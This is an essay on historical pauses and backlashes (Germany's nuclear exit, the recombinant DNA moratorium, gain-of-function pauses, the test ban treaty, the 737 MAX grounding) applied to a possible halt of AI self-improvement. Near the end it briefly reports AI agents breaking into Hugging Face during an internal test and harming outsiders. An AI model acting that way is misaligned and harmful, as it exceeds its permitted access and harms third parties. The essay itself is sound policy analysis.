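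Germany's complete exit from nuclear power is hard to explain by economics alone. Its reactors were supplying more than a fifth of the country's electricity, and they were profitable to run because the owners had long since paid for them. But Chernobyl had strengthened an anti-nuclear movement with its own political party, the Greens, and when the Greens joined the national government they helped pass a 2002 law to phase out nuclear power. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. A few months later an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the plant at Fukushima, and within days Merkel reversed course and had the oldest reactors shut down. Parliament then set an end date of 2022, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023, slightly late because of an energy crisis.

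German alarm about Chernobyl followed the issue-attention cycle and faded, but the party and the law were still there when the next alarm came. Even so, the last reactor closed 37 years after Chernobyl, and the reactors ran for nearly all of that time. German utilities, like American ones, had quietly stopped ordering new reactors by the early 1980s, before the accident.

Japan stopped the most abruptly. Nuclear power's share of its electricity fell from 29.2% in 2010 to 18.1% in 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident, according to Power Magazine, and no reactor in the country ran from September 2013 until August 2015. This nationwide shutdown was the closest thing in this history to a halt of the technology itself. But Japan has little fuel of its own, and imported gas was expensive. The utilities kept their idle reactors in working order, and a new regulator wrote stricter safety standards.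 The shutdown gave way to a process in which reactors restarted one at a time as they met those standards, and 14 had restarted by the end of 2024.

Fukushima had rather little effect on nuclear power in the United States, because there was little new construction to stop. Davis (2011) judged in *Prospects for Nuclear Power* that the chances of an American revival had been dim even before the accident.

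### The undamaged reactor goes back to work

Three Mile Island's surviving reactor closed in September 2019, although its licence ran until 2034, because its electricity could not compete with cheap natural gas. Its owner, Constellation, now plans to restart it under the name Crane Clean Energy Center. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports that federal regulators let Constellation transfer another plant's grid connection rights to the reactor in June 2026. In September the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's environmental review found no significant impact. The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* (2026) reports that residents remain worried, but that the reactor is on track to produce electricity by the middle of 2027. If it does, it will have been closed for economic reasons for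 almost eight years, longer than the six or so years it was closed after the accident.

The customers are largely AI companies and the firms that run data centres for them. Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) describes up to $4.4 billion in federal loans to restart Crane and two other closed plants, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa. All three shut early, mostly because of cost. Two now have contracts with large technology companies, which will pay a premium for carbon-free power for their data centres. The restarts are going ahead even though no commercial reactor is known to have come back after its owner began to decommission it, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, thinks the owners are spending too little on safety.

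New construction is also returning, at least in the form of permits. In 2026, after a 14-month review, the NRC gave the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, a permit to build the country's first small modular reactor (NRC, 2026). The agency also issued a permit for a gas-cooled design, its third for an advanced reactor that year (NRC, 2026).

### What this suggests about AI

Three Mile Island frightened the public, and the nuclear industry went into a long decline, but the accident was far from the only cause. Utilities had too many power stations on order, borrowing was ruinously expensive, and half the projects were already on hold. An AI disaster in late 2026 would hit an industry in the opposite position, one that needs enough electricity to bring closed reactors back into service. Investors and customers would have good reasons to wait out the alarm and pay for whatever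 safety measures the government required.

However, AI could come to resemble the nuclear industry of 1979. If companies overbuilt data centres, revenue disappointed and lenders pulled back, an accident that would have caused a short pause during the boom might end projects already in doubt. Predictions of an AI disaster's effect should therefore account for when in the investment cycle it happens as well as how many people it hurts.

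New safety rules would also affect AI differently. They hurt nuclear builders because a reactor took many years to finish and the requirements kept changing during construction. A developer trains a model in months and could design the next one to fit new rules from the start. Data centres are more like reactors, since they are large, expensive and fixed in one place, and local opponents have already stopped some of them. But rising construction costs would slow the supply of new computing power over years, while research continued on the chips already installed.

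The German phase-out shows that opponents of a profitable industry can close it if they win office and persist for decades. AI's opponents would have far less time if AI self-improvement took months or a few years. Continued development abroad would also be a bigger problem for them than foreign reactors were for the German Greens. China's nuclear output has grown almost ninefold over the past two decades, according to Pielke, through Fukushima and the whole of Germany's exit. Closing nearby reactors still gave Italian and German voters some protection from an accident, but closing one country's AI laboratories would protect its voters much less from an intelligence explosion that began in another.

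## Why did the moratorium on recombinant DNA end so quickly?

A halt to AI self-improvement would have to stop research, whereas opponents of nuclear power were trying to close an industry. The best-known example of a halt to research is the moratorium on recombinant DNA, which biologists imposed on themselves in July 1974. They lifted it seven months later, once they had agreed on safety rules. By 1981 the US government had loosened those rules so far that most experiments were exempt.

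Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, such as a toad and a bacterium. If they put it into a bacterium, the cell copies it each time it divides, and may also make the protein that the foreign gene codes for.

### The experiments that scientists agreed to defer

Concern about recombinant DNA goes back to 1971 and the laboratory of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Mertz dropped the project. According to *Asilomar and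 Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Berg at first saw no real danger, but he consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment that autumn. Donald Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in 1975 and issued the rules that replaced the moratorium.

By 1973 a new enzyme had made joining DNA much easier. At that summer's Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, Herbert Boyer described what it could do, and the participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), the conference's chairs, wrote that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked the academy for a study committee, and for guidelines "should that seem necessary", but didn't ask anyone to stop work.

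The academy put Berg in charge of the committee, which met for a single day in April 1974. Berg recalled one member, Norton Zinder, saying that people with any guts would tell their colleagues not to do the experiments. That July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids (small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. This type also included plasmids with new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
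- **Type 2:** joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself. Bacteria in the human body might pick up such DNA and cause cancer or other diseases.

The committee asked only that scientists think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria. All other work with the technique could continue, so the moratorium stopped only the experiments that worried the committee most. In its letter, the committee acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. It also proposed an international meeting for early 1975, so scientists knew when to expect a decision. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the moratorium.

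### Asilomar

About 150 molecular biologists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg had settled the invitation list himself. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for ending the moratorium without adopting the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed.

The next evening a panel of lawyers warned the scientists that the government would insist on a say. One lawyer described the lawsuits that an accident could bring, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the rules. Fredrickson reports that the warnings made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. In the morning nearly everyone voted for a statement that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five people,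 including Watson and Stanley Cohen, opposed the final document. Cohen, who had developed the technique with Boyer, objected that he had not seen the final wording.

The Asilomar conference replaced the moratorium with a graded set of precautions. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk and matched each level with safeguards. Minimal-risk work required ordinary good habits, such as not eating in the laboratory, while high-risk work required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. They also relied on biological containment, the use of bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

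Under the part of the moratorium that remained, scientists were not to clone DNA from highly dangerous germs, clone toxin genes, or grow more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. Berg and colleagues expected precautions to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved.

### The NIH guidelines

An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference. Detailed guidelines took another sixteen months, and by then the voluntary agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists", as Fredrickson recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. NIH released the guidelines on 23 June 1976 and described them as stricter than the Asilomar statement (NIH 1976).

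The guidelines prohibited some experiments and set a level of physical and biological containment for each of the others. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the levels. A P1 laboratory was like any hospital's microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, and P3 kept air flowing inward through the whole laboratory. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment ranged from EK1, which used a harmless laboratory strain called *E. coli* K-12 with approved plasmids or viruses, to EK3. For EK2 and EK3, researchers weakened the strain further, for instance by making it depend on nutrients scarce in nature, and sent NIH data on how well it survived.

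NIH could enforce the guidelines only on institutions it funded. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and companies could follow them voluntarily. The guidelines contained no procedure for changing them, so they barely changed for thirty months. After that they loosened quickly, as the list in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) shows.

| Date | Change to the guidelines |
|---|---|
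| December 1978 | Lower containment in general, exemptions for the least hazardous experiments, and a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some K-12 experiments, and many researchers had to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment again, and further changes to notification |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
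| April 1982 | Rules still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, with prior review for certain experiments |

The 1981 exemption probably mattered most, because about 80% of studies used K-12. That year two prominent biologists, including David Baltimore, a co-author of the 1974 letter, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. The committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory. Procedural rules tend to outlast the bans they replace, and these guidelines were still in force decades later.

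### Why the restrictions loosened

The moratorium ended quickly mainly because the scientists who had called for it also wrote the guidelines that replaced it. When it ended, most of the reassuring evidence about the technique's risks did not yet exist, and no company depended on the technique.

The scientists who observed the moratorium belonged to a small field. They met at the same conferences, published in the same journals and mostly relied on a few public funders, so anyone who broke the moratorium would probably have been found out and shunned. The field also had ties across borders, and Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, identify the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in guidelines on both sides of the ocean. But because the field regulated itself, the people whose work the moratorium delayed also decided when it ended. Science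 for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent Asilomar an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees Asilomar's legacy as this approach to self-regulation rather than any specific rule.

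The later relaxations owed more to evidence, most of it about K-12. Two British bacteriologists, Ephraim Anderson and Williams Smith, had presented some of it at Asilomar, and in 1975 they reported that the strain died out within days in people who swallowed it. Few of the molecular biologists had much training in infectious disease, and the pace of the conference left them little time to absorb such findings. In June 1977, participants at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Two years later Fredrickson wrote that the people who drafted the guidelines, given another chance, would surely have brought in experts on infection earlier.

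Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH ran the most direct test. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12 and fed the bacteria to mice. An opponent sued to block the study and lost in March 1978. The mice fed the bacteria did not become infected. Injecting some forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice, though far less readily than the virus itself, and critics thought NIH played this down. Rowe and Martin published the results in 1979, just after the first relaxation, so they mainly help explain the later ones.

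Another experiment addressed whether recombinant DNA was new. In 1977 Cohen and Shing Chang showed that *E. coli* cells could cut and rejoin DNA with the same enzyme that scientists used in test tubes. Cohen took this as evidence that nature had been making such molecules all along, while critics objected that the experiment's conditions were artificial.

These studies showed that K-12, the most common host, was weak, which is why it received the broadest exemption. They did not establish that recombinant DNA was safe in every organism.

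Commercial interest grew while the rules were in force. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Stanford argued that a patent would help it control how safely people used the technique. Yi finds little sign of such control in the race to clone the insulin gene, during which a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the NIH rules by using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. By the late 1970s, Yi writes, complaints about the effect of regulation and patents on science increasingly overshadowed worries about safety.

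The accident people feared also never happened. Talbot noted in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones over more than ten years with no demonstrated hazard. If a laboratory worker had died in 1977, even from an unrelated infection, the guidelines would probably have loosened much later.

### The dispute in Cambridge

Scientists' caution helped to alarm the public. Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. In June 1976 a local newspaper put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and the story reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes Vellucci as a populist who had long enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. At public hearings he asked whether such work belonged in one of the most densely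 populated cities in the country.

The city council treated recombinant DNA as a matter of public health, over which cities had broad legal powers, so it could act without waiting for Congress. It stopped P3 and P4 research at both universities for three months, later extended to about six. It also appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. According to Talbot, none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they reached almost the same answer as the scientists, recommending in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed the next month.

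The local rules lasted, and other towns copied them. By Scheffler's count, ninety communities in the Boston area had their own by 2024. Biotechnology companies came to prefer places with such rules, because the rules made conflict with neighbours less likely and reassured investors. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in Cambridge, and the company's president had to take samples from the sewers and answer the city's questions. The Boston area still developed the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

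### Why Congress passed nothing

Cambridge's example worried scientists, who feared a patchwork of local bans, and encouraged politicians who wanted a national law. Talbot counts 16 bills in Congress in 1977 alone, with proposals ranging from licensing laboratories to a total moratorium until the risks had been assessed. Two major bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

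Supporters of regulation disagreed about whether a federal law should stop cities and states from setting stricter rules. Scientists had been fairly indifferent until February 1977, when NIH invited some of their leaders to read the heavy penalties in the proposed laws. They then lobbied hard. The Falmouth consensus came a few months later, while Congress was still considering the bills, and Fredrickson saw legislators' enthusiasm cool over 1977 and 1978. The NIH guidelines probably also helped defeat the bills, because Congress could tell itself that somebody was already in charge. A milder bill in 1980, which would only have required companies and other researchers outside the guidelines to report their work, also failed.

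### A precaution taken before any harm

The moratorium shows that researchers can stop part of their own field quickly, and in many countries at once, without a law. It can't show how the public would react to an AI disaster, because the scientists acted before anything had gone wrong. Their list of forbidden experiments restricted the research itself, since the people who wrote it knew exactly which experiments they feared. Nobody has yet drawn up a comparable list for AI self-improvement.

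AI researchers would find this hard to copy. Most of the scientists at Asilomar worked on public grants, and no company's income depended on the experiments they deferred. Today companies own the frontier models and the chips that train them, and any company that slows down voluntarily risks losing ground to rivals that do not, which makes a joint slowdown hard to arrange. Since the incidents of 2026, the dangers of AI are also no longer all hypothetical.

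Safety evidence would also be less reassuring for AI. Once researchers had established that K-12 was feeble, thousands of laboratories could rely on the finding for years because the strain stayed feeble. A test showing that one AI model is harmless is much weaker evidence about the next one, especially if its successor is far more capable. But pressure to resume would build in the same way, since each month without an accident would make a halt look more like an overreaction.

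The moratorium also did not prevent secret work. The Asilomar participant list includes five Soviet scientists. At the time, the Soviet government was building Biopreparat, a secret network of laboratories that later engineered antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax, work much like the type 1 experiments. A government that wanted to continue AI research during an international halt could likewise send scientists to the meetings while doing the research in secret.

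### A death in a gene therapy trial

Gene therapy, which treats a disease by putting genes into a patient's cells, grew out of recombinant DNA, and it did have a fatal accident. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, died in September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he needed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the team had broken the trial's rules, and in January 2000 it halted all trials at the university's gene therapy institute. A few other sponsors paused similar studies. NIH then discovered that researchers had properly reported only 39 of 691 serious problems in trials that used this type of virus.

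The government demanded closer monitoring and better reporting of gene therapy trials, but it never stopped them all, and most continued. In 2003, after children in a French trial developed leukaemia, the FDA put more than two dozen American trials on hold because they used a similar type of virus. It later let such trials resume under tighter conditions. Investors became wary, and the first American approval of a gene therapy for an inherited disease came only in 2017.

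Gelsinger's death also interrupted a move towards looser rules. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) was part of an effort to scale back the committee that oversaw gene therapy trials. The extra scrutiny after 1999 lasted almost two decades, until NIH proposed in 2018 to drop its separate registration and reporting requirements because they duplicated other rules. The death halted only some trials, and only temporarily.

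### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a germ new or stronger abilities, sometimes to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2011 two teams reported making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and flu researchers responded with a voluntary pause that lasted about a year. In 2014 several blunders at federal laboratories renewed the alarm. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus, though nobody fell ill.

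That October the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, or better at spreading through the air among mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects at first, and NIH soon exempted around half of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for research that might create a potential pandemic germ.

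This pause lasted more than three years, over five times as long as the moratorium on recombinant DNA. Officials, not the researchers, decided when to lift it, and the work had few commercial backers to push for it to resume. The pause was also narrow enough that most virologists could carry on with their work. Alarm returned after years of argument about whether a laboratory leak had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

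The US government could act quickly on gain-of-function research because it funded the research. Withholding government funding would barely slow AI self-improvement, because the leading developers pay for their research with private money.

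## What did protest against nuclear fallout achieve?

Protest against nuclear fallout helped to end open-air testing by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, but those countries went on developing nuclear weapons. Fallout is radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion that later settles, sometimes on the far side of the world. Public alarm about it began in 1954 and contributed to an informal halt to all testing from 1958 to 1961 and to a 1963 treaty that banned all tests except those underground. The three governments then continued testing underground.

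Nuclear testing was much harder to stop than the recombinant DNA experiments, which biologists chose to defer themselves and which no military was waiting for. Each government believed that its security depended on testing and that a rival would gain if it paused. Governments may come to see AI in the same way.

### The *Lucky Dragon*

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the planners expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, about 1,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The bomb stood on a coral reef, so the blast produced an enormous amount of fallout. American forces did not evacuate the people of Rongelap, an atoll 110 miles away, until two days later.

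Fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, 14 miles outside the zone that the US Navy had declared dangerous. The test was secret until the boat reached port two weeks later with 23 contaminated men aboard. One died that September, and radiation probably contributed to his death.

Official attempts to calm people alarmed them more. According to Higuchi's *Political Fallout*, Japanese officials checked tuna against very strict limits to reassure shoppers, but they found more contaminated fish and set off a national panic. In Washington, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons program, was also trying to reassure the public when he told reporters that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city.

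Within weeks India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on testing. The heads of the American armed forces, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, rejected the idea on 30 April. They argued that the United States was ahead, and that the Soviet Union could use a pause to catch up and then break the agreement. The number of test explosions worldwide rose from 16 in 1954 to 55 in 1957.

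### Strontium in milk and teeth

Bravo injured people near the test site. The movement against testing grew once people elsewhere learned that fallout was in their own food. Strontium-90, a radioactive substance from nuclear explosions, gets into wheat and milk, and the body stores it in bones and teeth because it chemically resembles calcium.

In June 1956 American and British scientific committees published reports on fallout. They agreed that the genetic damage was small but disagreed strongly about whether strontium-90 would cause cancer, and Higuchi argues that this disagreement tied fallout firmly to the debate over a test ban. The share of Americans supporting a ban rose from 20% in 1954 to 63% in 1957. That year peace activists founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, which became the most important American group against testing. Residents and local scientists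 also began to measure radioactivity themselves and found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, which forced officials to admit that their assurances of safety had little scientific basis.

The best-known of these local projects was the Baby Tooth Survey, which the physicians Louise and Eric Reiss and other scientists started in St. Louis in December 1958. Parents sent in their children's baby teeth, and the researchers measured the strontium-90 in them. Children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much as children born in 1950. That finding came too late to persuade President John F. Kennedy to sign the treaty, though people often credit it with doing so. The children born in 1963 were still babies when he signed it and would not lose those teeth for years, so only the survey's earlier, less dramatic results could have influenced him.

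### A halt without a treaty

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which put the United States under pressure to do the same. President Dwight Eisenhower had worried about America's image since 1954, when he complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". His scientific advisers also gave him a military reason to stop testing. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that the United States would be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of 1958, so a ban would preserve its lead. That August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too, and negotiations on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October.

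The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain hurried through a last round of tests before their 1958 moratorium began. They set off 116 nuclear explosions that year, more than twice as many as in 1957. Advance notice of a halt to AI research would give developers the same reason to rush.

The moratorium covered every kind of nuclear test, above and below ground, although no inspectors enforced it. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) points out that it held for nearly three years and across two American presidencies. This is good evidence that rivals can jointly stop a whole category of experiment. But the moratorium did not bind every country, and France exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

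Public opinion had little to do with the end of the moratorium, at least in the United States. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) cites a poll from late 1959 in which 77% of Americans wanted the moratorium to continue. But the American and Soviet armed forces both pressed for new tests, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave in first, during a crisis over the status of West Berlin. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and exploded 58 bombs above ground before the end of the year, compared with 34 in all of 1958. A series that large takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union had evidently kept working on weapons during the moratorium. Kennedy resumed American testing two weeks after the first Soviet test.

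### Why the treaty left out underground tests

A test in the atmosphere scatters debris that other countries can collect by sampling the air. An underground test mostly shows up as a tremor, which can look like a small earthquake. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, and that inspectors would have to visit the site of any doubtful event.

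*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces how this problem defeated a complete ban. In January 1959 the United States announced that, according to new data, underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. The announcement was wrong because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet scientists rightly disputed the figures, but the Air Force's work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. A halt to AI research could run into the same problem if companies or intelligence agencies refused to share their evidence about what AI systems can do.

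The negotiators also argued over how many inspections to allow. American officials started from about 20 visits a year to Soviet territory and later treated 8 to 10 as enough. Kennedy was willing to consider five, but the Soviet government never agreed to more than three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

The United States had offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Such a ban needed no inspectors, but Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963. By then both sides could test underground. According to Higuchi, American opponents of arms control had developed underground testing so that the country could contain fallout without giving up tests, and Soviet scientists, torn between security and the danger of fallout, later developed it too. Underground testing let both governments meet the protesters'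 most popular demand and keep their weapons programmes.

### Public opinion and the missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and both leaders became keener on an agreement. Kennedy called for a fresh start in a speech at American University in June 1963. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

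The timing suggests that diplomacy mattered more than public opinion. Most Americans had wanted a test ban since 1957, but they did not get a lasting one until the Cuban Missile Crisis had badly frightened their leaders. Kennedy was mainly concerned about the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, says Kennedy stepped up his efforts after the crisis because countries without the bomb would find it hard to develop powerful missile warheads without tests.

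Other evidence suggests that protest played a larger part. Kennedy resumed testing underground in 1961 but waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. Higuchi finds that some leaders and advisers still considered fallout morally objectionable even while both countries were testing again. The treaty is poor evidence either way, because it banned the tests that caused fallout, as protesters wanted, but those were also the tests each side could detect from abroad.

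Protest and diplomacy also overlapped. Wittner's *Looking Back* describes the critical role of Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had co-chaired SANE and acted as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World*, Cousins eased Khrushchev's suspicions and wrote part of Kennedy's June speech.

Public support helped again when the treaty went to the Senate. The Joint Chiefs could have defeated it there, and they approved it only on certain conditions, including further testing. The Senate ratified it by 80 votes to 19.

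Protest probably persuaded politicians that a ban was worth pursuing and made open-air tests embarrassing, while the missile crisis persuaded Kennedy and Khrushchev to settle. The treaty took effect nine years and seven months after the Bravo test. If an AI disaster led to a binding rule at that speed, the rule would come too late for most of the takeoffs that people worry about.

### Testing before and after

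Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* lists explosions by year. The table adds them up, counting all of 1963 as "before". The American figures include the two bombs dropped on Japan, and "above ground" includes a few underwater tests.

| Country | Above ground, to 1963 | Above ground, from 1964 | Underground, to 1963 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 0 | 132 | 683 |
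| Soviet Union | 219 | 0 | 2 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 46 | 5 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 23 | 0 | 22 |

The United States and the Soviet Union set off about twice as many nuclear explosions after the treaty as before it. Boyer notes that American testing was more frequent in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before. That comparison is a little unfair because the earlier period includes the moratorium, but the United States also set off more explosions from 1964 to 1968 (229) than from 1954 to 1958 (151), the five years before the moratorium.

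Arsenals grew too. The American stockpile rose from about 28,000 warheads in 1963 to a peak of about 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet one rose from roughly 4,000 to about 40,000 by the mid-1980s. The United States also developed missiles that could each carry up to 16 warheads and aim them at separate targets.

Fallout, by contrast, declined sharply. By the time of the treaty, atmospheric tests had roughly doubled the concentration of radioactive carbon-14 in the air of the northern hemisphere. About half of the excess was gone a decade later, as the oceans and plants absorbed it and few new tests added more. France and China never signed and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Many underground tests also leaked radioactive material into the air, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

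### Did the movement succeed?

On one reading, the backlash worked because it ended the harm that provoked it. A 2001 government study tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Continued open-air testing would have caused more deaths there and elsewhere. The restriction on such testing also long outlasted the public alarm. Higuchi observes that no newly declared nuclear country has ever tested in the atmosphere, and that France and China, which had not signed the test ban treaty, also came under pressure over fallout.

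Boyer argues that the protest failed. He quotes Bernard Feld, an arms-control specialist, who thought the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster". Public concern collapsed almost at once. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, and by 1965 only 16% did. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded in 1964 when only 25 turned up.

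Boyer gives several reasons for this loss of interest. The treaty looked like progress, and once tests had moved underground, people no longer saw mushroom clouds on the news or read about radioactive milk. Nuclear strategy was also too technical for most people to follow. But he concedes that some of the calm was reasonable, since relations with the Soviet Union had improved and war had become less likely. The polls therefore can't show how much of the drop the treaty caused.

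Both readings are right about the facts. Some protesters wanted to stop the poisoning of milk and others wanted to stop the arms race, and a campaign against fallout could unite them only until the government gave the first group what it wanted. The treaty failed to halt the development of nuclear weapons because the armed forces could do nearly all the testing they needed underground. A complete test ban took until 1996 to negotiate, and it had still not entered into force as of October 2025, according to the Arms Control Association.

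### Moving AI out of sight

A ban on only the public release of powerful AI models could have a similar effect, because developers could still deploy them internally. The public would see fewer alarming failures, and many of the people who had demanded action would probably conclude that the government had dealt with the problem.

Lawmakers would be tempted to write the rule this way because it is easy to check whether a company is selling a new model. It is much harder to tell whether AI agents in a data centre are improving the next model or doing routine work for customers, much as it was hard to tell a small underground nuclear test from an earthquake.

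The comparison with AI has limits. Governments paid for nuclear weapons even when the tests were hidden, whereas AI companies rely on customers and investors. A ban on releasing their best models would cut their income, which might slow their research considerably even if the ban didn't cover research. Hiding AI development would also do less to hide the harm. Testing bombs underground removed most of the fallout, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 harmed outsiders during an internal test. More incidents like that could keep the public alarmed in a way that underground explosions in Nevada did not.

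## Does grounding one product stop the technology?

Halting one product usually doesn't stop the rest of the technology. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people, but airlines kept flying nearly every other kind of aircraft. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest AI models. Rival companies' models stayed on sale, and Anthropic's were available again in under three weeks.

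After an AI accident, a government would probably try this kind of halt first, because it is easy to check.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both planes were nearly new 737 MAXs that crashed minutes after takeoff.

The two crashes shared a cause, flight-control software called MCAS. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled. When a sensor showed the nose too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor, which gave false readings on both flights, so the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to bring it back up.

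Nine days after the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, ordered airlines to give pilots a revised emergency procedure, but it did not ground the MAX. The second crash made the first look like part of a pattern, as Kingdon's transport experts would have expected. China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, and Indonesia, Singapore, Australia, Britain, the European Union and Canada followed within two days. The FAA did not ground it until later on 13 March, when satellite tracking data and wreckage suggested that the two crashes were linked.

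In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2020) listed seven problems, each with its own remedy.

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on a single sensor | The software now uses both of the plane's sensors |
| MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly | It can act only once each time the nose rises too high |
| Repeated pushes could leave pilots unable to raise the nose | A limit always leaves pilots enough control |
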